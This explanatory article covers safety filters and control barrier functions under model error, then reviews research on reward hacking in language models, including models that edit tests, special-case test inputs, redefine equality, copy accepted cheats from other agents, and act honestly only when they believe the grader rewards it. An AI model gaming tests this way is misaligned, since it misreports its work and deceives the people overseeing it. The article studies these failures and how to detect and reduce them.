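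A low rate of corrections by the filter is encouraging, but it covers only the states the agent visited with the filter on. A single early correction can keep a robot out of a long series of states it has not learned to handle.

The override rate can also change when conditions do. In Haroon and colleagues' cart task, the filter overrode the trained agent on 0.04% of steps under normal conditions. When they made the system 30% lighter without retraining the agent, the rate rose to 13.91%, and every run still ended safely. An engineer who had removed the filter because of the first figure would not have had it when the agent needed it. Training on a range of masses made the agent much less sensitive to the change, but that requires knowing in advance that the mass might vary.

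## How do barrier-based controllers behave when their model is wrong?

Many safety filters choose each correction by solving a small optimization problem that contains the safety check. A common type uses a *control barrier function* (CBF), a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The controller limits how fast h can fall, and it needs a model of the system to predict that rate. If the model is wrong, the system can leave the safe set even though the controller's predictions satisfy the limit.

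### The barrier condition

Suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control, f describes how the system moves without control, and g describes what the control adds. The barrier condition is:

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

The left side is the predicted rate of change of h, and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The condition allows h to fall quickly deep inside the safe set, where h is large, but not at all on the edge. The function h is a valid CBF if every state has some available control that satisfies the condition.

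At each moment, the controller receives a desired control u_des, which may come from a planner, a trained agent or a person, and solves a quadratic program:

- minimize ‖u − u_des‖²
- subject to the barrier condition

The solution is the allowed control closest to the desired one, so this is a projection filter.

Suppose a vehicle is approaching a line it must not cross and can set its speed directly. If h is its distance from the line in meters and α is 2 per second, the condition limits its speed toward the line to 2h meters per second. If the desired speed is 6 meters per second, the program changes nothing until the vehicle is 3 meters away. It then allows 4 meters per second at 2 meters and 2 meters per second at 1 meter. The vehicle keeps getting closer to the line but never reaches it.

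Nothing in the program rewards being near the edge, and if the desired control is to turn around, the program does not change it. But if the desired control keeps pointing across the edge, the barrier condition is active at every moment, so h falls as fast as the condition allows and the system ends up at the edge. An agent trained to maximize reward will often supply that kind of desired control, for the same reasons that optimal plans use up their slack.

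### How far an error can push the system

Suppose the true rate of change of h can be worse than the model predicts by up to d. The controller still enforces its condition on the predicted rate, so the true rate satisfies only:

dh/dt ≥ −αh − d

In the worst case the two sides are equal, and h stops changing when −αh − d = 0, which gives h = −d/α. With α = 2 and d = 0.1, the vehicle settles 0.05 meters beyond the line. At that point the condition requires it to reverse at 0.1 meters per second, which exactly cancels the error. Starting from h₀, the full solution is:

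h(t) ≥ −d/α + (h₀ + d/α)e^(−αt)

If the error has the opposite sign, the vehicle settles 0.05 meters short of the line. So if favorable and unfavorable errors are equally likely, a barrier controller under constant outward pressure violates its constraint about half the time, just like the planner that always drives at its estimated speed limit. But the violation stays small because the controller keeps correcting it. Without feedback, an error of 0.1 meters per second would carry the vehicle 1 meter too far in 10 seconds.

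A larger α makes the violation smaller. With α = 10, it is only 0.01 meters, but the vehicle keeps its speed of 6 meters per second until it is 0.6 meters from the line. A real vehicle might not be able to brake that hard.

### Margins and enlarged safe sets

The usual protection is to demand more than the basic condition. If r is an upper limit on the size of the model's error, the *robust* barrier condition is:

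∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x) + ‖∇h(x)‖r

An error of size r reduces the rate of change of h by at most ‖∇h(x)‖r, and the reduction is largest when the error points straight at the edge. The extra term covers that worst case, so the true system satisfies the original condition. With r = 0.1, the vehicle stops at the line under the worst error and 0.05 meters short of it if the model is perfect.

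Designers often don't know r. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, propose a margin that doesn't require it. Let y measure how strongly the control affects h in the current state. Their main example adds the margin γ₁y + γ₂y², where γ₁ and γ₂ are positive constants. If the control the system carries out differs from the intended one by at most d̄, there are two cases:

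- If d̄ ≤ γ₁, the original safe set stays guaranteed.
- If d̄ > γ₁, the guarantee covers a larger set, in which h ≥ −(d̄ − γ₁)²/(4γ₂α).

Minimizing γ₁y + γ₂y² − d̄y over y gives the largest possible shortfall, and dividing that by α as before gives the second case. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 and α = 2, errors of up to 0.2 leave the original guarantee intact, and an error of 0.4 extends the set to h ≥ −0.025. A system that starts outside the guaranteed set also moves back toward it. The designer needs to know d̄ only to work out which guarantee applies. However, a stronger condition requires stronger control, which a system with limited brakes or motors may be unable to provide.

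Errors in measuring the state are harder to handle. The controller computes its control from the estimated state, and any difference between that control and the right one for the true state acts like a control error. The size of this difference depends on how sharply the controller responds to small changes in the state. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that very large values of γ₁ and γ₂ sharpen this response, which can reduce the measurement error the system tolerates.

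The method was tested on a simulated robot in a corridor, with an estimated state that always looked safer than the true one. Under an ordinary control barrier function (CBF), the robot left the safe set at error levels as small as 0.1. Under the tested method with γ₁ = γ₂ = 2, it stayed safe at that level but kept near the middle of the corridor and did not follow its intended path.

An earlier approach, the *measurement-robust* CBF, builds a known limit on the measurement error into the CBF condition. It keeps the system in the original safe set as long as the error stays within that limit. But some systems with a valid CBF have no measurement-robust one, and the approach doesn't guarantee that a system outside the set will return to it. In a one-variable example, Nanayakkara and colleagues started the system slightly outside the safe set. Above a certain measurement error, the state grew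 without bound under the measurement-robust controller but stayed bounded under theirs.

### A margin that changes the errors it has to cover

A designer can also choose r by running the system many times, recording the largest model error in each run, and setting r to cover 90% of the runs, as with a conformal margin. But putting r into the barrier condition changes the controller, which then takes the system to different states and applies different controls, where the model's errors may be larger.

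Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example in which this makes a safe system unsafe. The state is a single number x, the safe set is x ≥ 0, and runs start at random between 0 and 1. The model predicts that x changes at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction of the control's effect wrong. With the values they use in their plots, the example goes as follows:

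1. The calibration policy always applies u = −0.3. In reality this makes x rise, so every run is safe.
2. The model's error has size (2 + x)|u|. Over runs of 2 time units, a margin of r = 1.34 covers the largest error in 90% of runs.
3. The designer puts this margin into the barrier condition with h = x and α = 0.5, which requires u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x. The desired control is still −0.3, so for x between 0 and 1 the program chooses u = 1.34 − 0.5x.
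4. According to the model, this positive control pushes x away from the edge. In reality x falls at a rate of at least 1.34, and every run leaves the safe set within 0.75 time units.

The new controller's model error is at least 2.5 from the start of every run, nearly twice the margin. The calibration runs did not reveal this because they had no positive control.

The margin itself causes the failure. Without it, the condition would be u ≥ −0.5x, the program would never return a positive control inside the safe set, and x would never fall. Recalibrating with the new controller would not help, because a larger margin leads to a stronger control in the wrong direction. For a run that starts at x = 0, a margin of r produces an error of 2r, so no margin can cover the error it creates.

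Few real models have the sign of the control wrong, and engineers would probably notice if theirs did. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose a repair for milder cases, which limits how much the error can grow when the margin changes:

1. Run the current controller, which has margin r_old, and find the error q that covers slightly more than 90% of runs. The excess allows for having only a limited number of runs.
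2. Find κ, an upper limit on how much a run's largest error can change for each unit of change in the margin.
3. Choose the smallest new margin r that satisfies r ≥ q + κ|r − r_old|.
4. Repeat with the new controller.

If r_old = 2, q = 1.5 and κ = 0.3, simple recalibration would set the new margin to 1.5. The repair sets it to 1.62, because changing the controller could raise the error to that level. With a chosen level of confidence, at least 90% of the next controller's runs are then safe. The formula works only if κ is below 1, so it does not apply to the example with the wrong sign, where κ is at least 2. The theoretical value of κ grows exponentially with the length of a run, so designers may have to estimate it from data.

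### Three tests of the repair

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the repair in three simulations. In the first, a controller had to bring a pendulum to rest upright, which tests stability rather than avoidance of unsafe states. In the second, a point had to cross a maze of 17 round obstacles while disturbances near each obstacle changed its direction. The table gives the results of the final round, which had 100 pendulum runs and 500 maze runs. Coverage is the share of runs in which the model's error stayed within the margin.

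| How the margin was set | Pendulum coverage | Pendulum runs that were stable | Maze coverage | Maze runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated once | 98% | 100% | 66.8% | 100% |
| Simple recalibration each round | 99% | 100% | 87.2% | 100% |
| Repair | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |

Having some margin made a large difference in both tests. Without any, only 36% of the pendulum runs were stable and 26.2% of the maze runs were safe.

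In the maze, calibrating only once reduced coverage from the intended 90% to 66.8%, so the circular effect occurs even with an ordinary kind of model error. But it caused no collisions, probably because the robust condition assumes the whole error points toward the obstacle, whereas a disturbance that turns the point's direction often pushes it partly sideways. The three margins were also close together, at 2.25, 2.34 and 2.38.

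In the third test, a simulated quadcopter had to fly through a corridor between columns. A large margin put parts of the corridor off limits, so the quadcopter braked sharply when it reached them, and the model was least accurate during sharp braking. With the initial margin of 2, the quadcopter tried to go around the obstacles altogether. With a margin of 0.671, calibrated once, it entered the course but got stuck. The circular effect hindered the quadcopter's progress but did not make it less safe. With the margin the repair settled on, it flew through consistently and kept its distance from the columns.

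The proof that the margins converge requires κ to be below one third. Only the maze test meets that requirement, with κ at 0.3; the pendulum test used 0.8 and the quadcopter test 0.6. The wrong-sign example, in which calibration turned a safe system into an unsafe one, is a constructed case, and none of the three tests reproduces it.

### Which errors are dangerous

*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* tests a planner that, like a barrier controller, relies on a measure of safety and a model of motion, though it is not a barrier controller itself. This is the planner that stopped short of its goal when its safety measurements were noisy. It samples 1,200 candidate paths of eight steps each, filters out those that break a limit, and uses the best of the rest to guide the next round of sampling. The experiments made the safety measure and the motion model wrong in turn.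 The table gives the results across five runs for each case. A negative distance means that the path entered the forbidden disk.

| Source of error | Closest approach to the goal | Smallest distance from the disk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Safety distances learned from the whole workspace | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Safety distances learned from half the workspace | 3.31 | 0.61 |
| Random noise in the safety distances | 3.94 | 1.00 |
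| Wrong speed in the motion model | 0.23 | −0.27 |

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.35 units. A path passes or fails based on its lowest reading. If all eight steps are equally far from the limit, that reading is about 0.5 units too low on average, which makes the check more cautious. Choosing among 1,200 paths has the opposite effect because it favors paths whose readings are too high, but this effect was smaller in this experiment.

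Even a perfect check cannot correct a wrong speed in the motion model, because it tests the predicted path rather than the one the vehicle follows. The planner's efficient route around the disk also left little room for the real path to deviate from the predicted one.

Errors in a safety measure can be dangerous too, not only errors in a motion model. The network trained on half the workspace happened to produce cautious estimates for the other half, but nothing guarantees that. Thind and colleagues' learned constraints often understated the danger of the plans their optimizers returned. Nanayakkara and colleagues' corridor robot also had a correct motion model, but it left the safe set because its measurements were wrong in the unsafe direction at every step. Unlike random noise, which changes from step to step, a constant error can make every step look safer than it is.

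Stopping short is also safe only if the system can stop in the available distance. In a separate test with exact safety distances, the same planner controlled a body with momentum, starting 1.6 units from the disk. At a speed of 1.4, the body needed 0.82 units to stop and steered around the disk by leaving its lane. At a speed of 2.0, it needed 1.67 units and entered the disk.

### A robot that misjudges its position

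The feedback that keeps a barrier controller's violations small also can't correct a constant measurement error. If the vehicle's sensor overstates the remaining distance by 0.2 meters, the controller stops the vehicle 0.2 meters past the line. Increasing α doesn't help, because the error can't be detected from the controller's measurements.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) tested a barrier-based controller on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The robot had to walk past two obstacles using only its own estimate of its position, while a motion-capture system recorded its true position. It underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and the researchers added a constant sideways error of 15 centimeters.

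With an ordinary CBF, the robot collided in three of ten trials, once with the first obstacle and twice with the second. A collision means the robot's center entered a zone around the obstacle that allows for the size of the robot's body. The robot's starting position determined which error mattered. When it started on one side, the sideways error made the first obstacle seem farther off its path than it was. When it started on the other side, the sideways error would have steered it clear of the second obstacle, but by then it had walked much farther than it had estimated, so it turned too late.

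With a learned measurement-robust CBF, the robot had no collisions in ten trials, but the sample is small. If both controllers were equally likely to collide, all three collisions would happen with the ordinary one about 10% of the time. The researchers also gave the learned version a limit on the position error that covered both the sideways error and the growing drift, so the trials don't show what happens when that limit is too low.

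The learned version builds on a more formal one, in which Rober and colleagues calculate the worst value of the control-independent part of the barrier condition over all the states the robot might be in. They then train a neural network to predict the extra margin this requires, and adjust it in simulation, penalizing both collisions and unnecessary changes to the desired control. The network is faster and less cautious than the worst-case calculation, but it has no formal guarantee.

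Their larger simulations support the same conclusion. In 1,000 runs with a 12-variable quadcopter model, the ordinary CBF had unsafe outcomes in 0.1% of runs at an error level of 0.1 and in 17.7% at 0.3. At the higher level, Nanayakkara and colleagues' method had unsafe outcomes in 15.5% of runs with its two constants set to 0.2 and in 3.8% with both set to 1. The new methods had no unsafe outcomes and on average took only slightly longer to reach the goal (4.56 seconds for the learned version, compared with 4.50 for the ordinary CBF).

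A method that required one control to be safe for every possible state had no unsafe runs either, but 2% of its runs ran out of time. In a simpler two-dimensional test, such methods had trouble choosing which way to turn when an obstacle was straight ahead. If the robot might be slightly left or slightly right of the obstacle's center, no single turn moves it away from the obstacle in both cases.

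### Proving that a learned barrier is valid

For complicated systems, finding a valid h by hand is difficult, so researchers often train a neural network to act as one. Good performance on training examples does not make the network a valid barrier, because it may fail at states between or beyond them. A verifier instead tries to prove two statements about every state in a region:

- Wherever the state is unsafe, h is negative.
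- Wherever h is zero or positive, some available control satisfies the barrier condition.

If both are true, a controller can keep the modeled system inside the learned safe set forever.

In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) divide the region into small cells. In each cell they calculate simple upper and lower limits on the network's value, its gradient and the system's motion. If the limits prove the statements for the whole cell, the cell passes. If they prove a statement false somewhere in the cell, the barrier is invalid. Otherwise the method splits the cell in two and tries again.

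On six test problems, the method verified the entire region in 1.7 seconds to 36 minutes, and the longest run required about 3 million cells. An older solver, dReal, took more than 10 minutes on the easiest problem. Cells needed the most splitting where either h or the slack in the barrier condition was close to zero. A desired control that points outward holds the system at the edge of the learned safe set, where h is close to zero.

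Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SEEV*, verify networks built from flat pieces joined at creases. They look for three kinds of counterexample:

- an unsafe state that the network includes in its safe set (a false acceptance)
- a state on the edge of the learned set, within one flat piece, from which no available control keeps the system inside
- a similar failure at a crease, where the conditions for the adjoining pieces have to fit together

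Zhang and colleagues add the counterexamples to the training data and retrain the network, so they use the verifier to improve the barrier as well as to approve it. They also train the network to have fewer pieces along the edge, which leaves less to verify.

Both methods assume the equations of motion are correct. A completed proof therefore rules out mistakes in the network, but not in the system model, the measurements, or the designer's description of which states are unsafe. In the wrong-sign example, h = x passes verification because, under the model, some control can always push x upward.

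A controller with a verified barrier may recover from model errors less well than the earlier formula suggests. The limit of −d/α holds only if the controller can push the system back once h is negative, which requires the barrier condition to be satisfiable slightly outside the safe set. Vertovec and colleagues' second statement covers only states where h is zero or positive, and Zhang and colleagues check the edge of the safe set. If a model error carries the system just outside, the proof does not guarantee that any control can bring it back.

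Designers could address both problems by verifying that the barrier condition holds in a band outside the edge, and by widening the limits on the system's motion to include a range of model errors. The proof would then cover every system within that range. But designers would still have to choose the range, and in the maze, a range measured with one controller was too narrow for the next.

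## What does reward hacking in language models show about checks used in training?

A barrier controller uses its safety check to correct an action that something else proposed, but when developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the check often defines the goal. The model writes answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a test suite that runs the model's code, a *reward model* (a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer), or another language model that applies a written rubric. *Reward hacking* means scoring well without doing what the developers wanted the score to measure.

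### A limit to satisfy and a score to maximize

The speeding vehicle's planner maximizes speed subject to a limit, so it favors a plan that the check wrongly allows only if that plan is also fast. But if the check's verdict is itself the reward, every wrongly accepted answer gets full reward, whatever else is wrong with it.

Once a model passes every test in a test suite, it has nothing more to gain, but a reward model's score has no natural stopping point, so training can keep optimizing for a higher one. Any error in the reward model can matter if it gives a bad answer the highest score.

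The comparison with the edge of a safe set therefore holds only in part. Suppose a program is meant to calculate income tax and is tested on ten incomes. A program that stores the ten expected answers passes every test but is useless for any other income. A margin does not help, because this program is far from an acceptable tax calculator and would still pass if the pass mark rose from 90% to 100%. The argument about selection applies better, because training tries many answers and reinforces those that score highest on the check, including any that score highly by mistake.

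### The gold score that rose and then fell

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect for reward models. Human judgments are expensive, so a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people:

1. The gold model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs.
2. Proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from 90% of those choices.
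3. The researchers optimized a language model against a proxy. They used either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and returns the one the proxy scores highest.
4. The gold model scored the results.

As optimization continued, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted both against the distance between the optimized model π and the original model π₀:

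d = √KL, where KL = E[log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

The average is over answers y from the optimized model, so KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much more likely that model is to give its answers than the original was. For best-of-n sampling, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, which makes d about 2.4 for n = 1,000. With the original model's average score set to zero, these curves fit the gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
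- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Where either curve returns to zero, optimization has produced no net gain as measured by the gold model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

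Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent normal noise with the same variance as the gold score, the gold score rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score. The optimizer's curse therefore slows the rise in the gold score here but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher well after extra length stops helping. Thind and colleagues' optimizer probably found many of its unsafe plans in the same way.

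Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty worked much like early stopping and did not raise the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. Their formula suggests that collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the proxy during optimization would help. If the constants stay the same and the distances are additive, dividing the optimization into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd log k.

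### What later work changed

Some newer methods train the language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic fit. Overoptimization therefore persisted without a separate reward model, even after correcting for answer length.

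Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their model, the true rewards of different answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL of at most K, the average gain in true reward is at most:

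σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second term in the minimum appears because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. Choosing the best of m equally promising answers gains about σ√(2 log m), which grows very slowly with m. If p is 1%, 600 comparisons support a KL divergence from the original model of about 2.6, and 300,000 comparisons support about 8.7. Moving further than that brings no additional gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

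Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the square root. They located each peak by measuring the gold score. A developer who has only the proxy cannot do this and has to decide when to stop in some other way.

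### Tests that no honest program can pass

Reward-model studies measure a gradual loss of quality, while test suites let researchers look for individual cheats. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took coding tasks and changed their tests to contradict the written instructions. A *one-off* change alters one expected answer, and a *conflicting* change adds a test that contradicts an existing one. They told the models to follow the instructions over the tests, so any program that passes the tests must violate the instructions. In the terms used for planners, the true and specified sets do not overlap, so every acceptance is false.

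GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting versions of tasks from SWE-bench, which involve repairing real software with many files. It cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off versions of short programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Models sometimes edited the tests despite an instruction not to, wrote code that recognized particular test inputs, or redefined "equal" so that any answer would match.

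Cheating depended heavily on the instructions and on whether the model had another way out. The table shows the conflicting versions.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
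| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The strictest instructions told models to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on the OpenAI models. Letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate across all models from 33% to 38% on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and the average pass rate from 80% to 83% on the ordinary tasks.

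Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but models also solved fewer ordinary tasks, because the tests contain information about what the code should do. Read-only tests restored performance on ordinary tasks and stopped models from editing the tests, but models could still write code just to pass them. Building a safety check into a planner involves the same trade-off.

These percentages describe models in situations where honest work always fails the check. In ordinary tasks a correct program usually passes, so a model gains less by cheating. The benchmark also tests finished models, so it cannot show which part of their training caused their behavior.

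Zhong and colleagues also tested language models as monitors for cheating. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheats on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. Training a model against such a monitor may leave misconduct that the monitor no longer detects.

### When other agents can see the cheat

Agents increasingly work in teams that share code, so whether a check passes one agent's work can influence the others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. The experiments used LiveCodeBench problems with a faulty test from Zhong and colleagues' benchmark. Every agent was told not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task.

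When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

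Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When an audit note showed that someone had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them (34%) cheated anyway. That is far below 94%, so rejection had some effect. But it is also far above the 7% for agents working alone, so the rejected cheats still influenced the next agent's work.

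There are two plausible explanations. The first is that an acceptance may act as permission, which fits the large effect of changing only the label. The second is that the record also contains working code that passes the faulty test, and a rejection doesn't remove it. If the second explanation matters, deleting rejected cheats should help more than labeling them, but Vaid leaves that for future research.

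In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbors, without labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the first cheat, 30% of agents were cheating, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Warnings worked much less well after the system had accepted a cheat. In one comparison, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

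Cheating carried over to new problems only in some conditions. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Most of these agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

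### What training adds

Vaid's models did not change during the experiments, so these results concern how agents respond to a check rather than what they learn from one. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested learning directly, with four training environments that each contained a loophole. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

Models can also apply what they learn to exploits they have not seen. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned two models on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 new types. When asked to look for exploits, both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B fewer than 5%. The models were about equally able to find exploits but differed in how often they used them unasked, which a test of ability alone would have missed.

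A more general worry is that training teaches a model to pursue the grader's approval. Such a model behaves exactly like one that wants what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world where the grader rewards one behavior and the developer's leadership (or its users) wants the opposite.
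2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how much the behavior followed the grader's supposed preference.

The swap matters because a model that learns only what the grader rewards might reasonably assume users want the same thing. To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

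They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between finishing the task and keeping a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

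The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents. The larger change came when the model believed that the grader rewards honesty. It then kept its promise most of the time, so its honesty depended on what it thought would score well.

This comparison involves only two versions, but a broader test gave a similar result. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models' neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference during training. The choices changed much less when the documents set users against leadership instead. Training that rewards cheating had an even stronger effect. The average shift toward the grader was 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reward-hack, compared with 33 in the ordinary model.

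A model that pursues approval may also do well on an outside test if it can tell that someone is grading it and what the grader wants. The test can share this weakness with the training grader even if its data and code are separate from those used in training.

### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Developers usually respond to a narrow exploit by training on more kinds of task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, also favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. The prediction comes from their framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, which describes which pressures during training make a trait more common.

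Suppose a training run has 10,000 attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can earn reward 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn reward at most 100 times, but the general strategy of working out what the grader checks and satisfying it can still earn reward in all 10,000 attempts.

A related calculation shows how a trait spreads. Let z be 1 for answers that have the trait and 0 for the rest, and let w be the factor by which an update multiplies an answer's probability. The trait's share of answers then changes by:

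Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)

This is a simple form of the *Price equation* from evolutionary biology. If 10% of answers have the trait and an update makes them 1.5 times as likely on average, the share rises to 15%. The equation holds even if the trait does not cause the higher reward. In a small simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trait that played no part in the reward became more common because it tended to occur in good answers, and became rarer when the correlation was negative.

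*Physics of RL* analyzes another simple model and reaches the same hypothesis, that enough variety in training lets reasoning about reward dominate by the end even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes. These models are idealized and don't establish how much variety would be enough for a real language model. The o3 results fit the prediction but do not test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared different stages of one run rather than runs with more and less variety.

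This argument also applies to good strategies. Telling the truth works in many environments if every grader rewards it, so varied training could spread honesty in the same way.

### Training that improved behavior on held-out checks

An experiment at OpenAI suggests that it can. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations designed to reward 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risk. They gave a baseline model the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

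On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The more important test used 53 evaluations that other researchers had built independently, with different formats and graders. The trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The improvements included less reward hacking on two outside benchmarks.

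Overlap between the training and test topics does not explain the gains. When the 5% contained only health conversations, the model improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of reward hacking in code. When the researchers instead left out all health and science conversations, the model still improved on health evaluations.

This experiment differed from the environments with loopholes in two ways. Each conversation had its own criteria, which described both a good response and the failures to avoid, so training rewarded the desired behavior itself rather than an outcome that a shortcut could also reach. The conversations also involved competing interests or uncertain facts, so neither general helpfulness nor a flat refusal would score well. As a result, the model had fewer easy ways to satisfy the check without learning the behavior.

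Jagadeesh and colleagues found that scores on different alignment evaluations tend to rise and fall together, so the 53 evaluations do not provide 53 independent confirmations. The scores could also have improved partly because the model got better at recognizing what graders reward. There is some evidence against that explanation, because after further training on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, the model with the beneficial-trait training kept more of its good behavior than the baseline did. Applying Højmark and colleagues' belief test to both models would test the explanation more directly.

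*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models and its own synthetic data, since OpenAI's data are not public. GPT-OSS-20B improved on topics left out of training and on alignment benchmarks, and became harder to steer toward bad behavior with hostile prompts. Other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve.

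## How much protection does a second, separate check add?

Safety checks, like the evaluations in OpenAI's experiment, are not always independent of each other. A second check can make a system much safer or barely safer, depending on how often it misses the same plans as the first.

Engineers keep a check separate partly because a separate check can be small enough to verify completely, and partly because two imperfect checks may rarely fail on the same plan. Only the second reason depends on independence.

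### A check small enough to verify

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. These users could write their own programs, so a malicious user could look for a way around the operating system's controls. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the reference monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that user is authorized to do. It has to meet three requirements:

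- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every access, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

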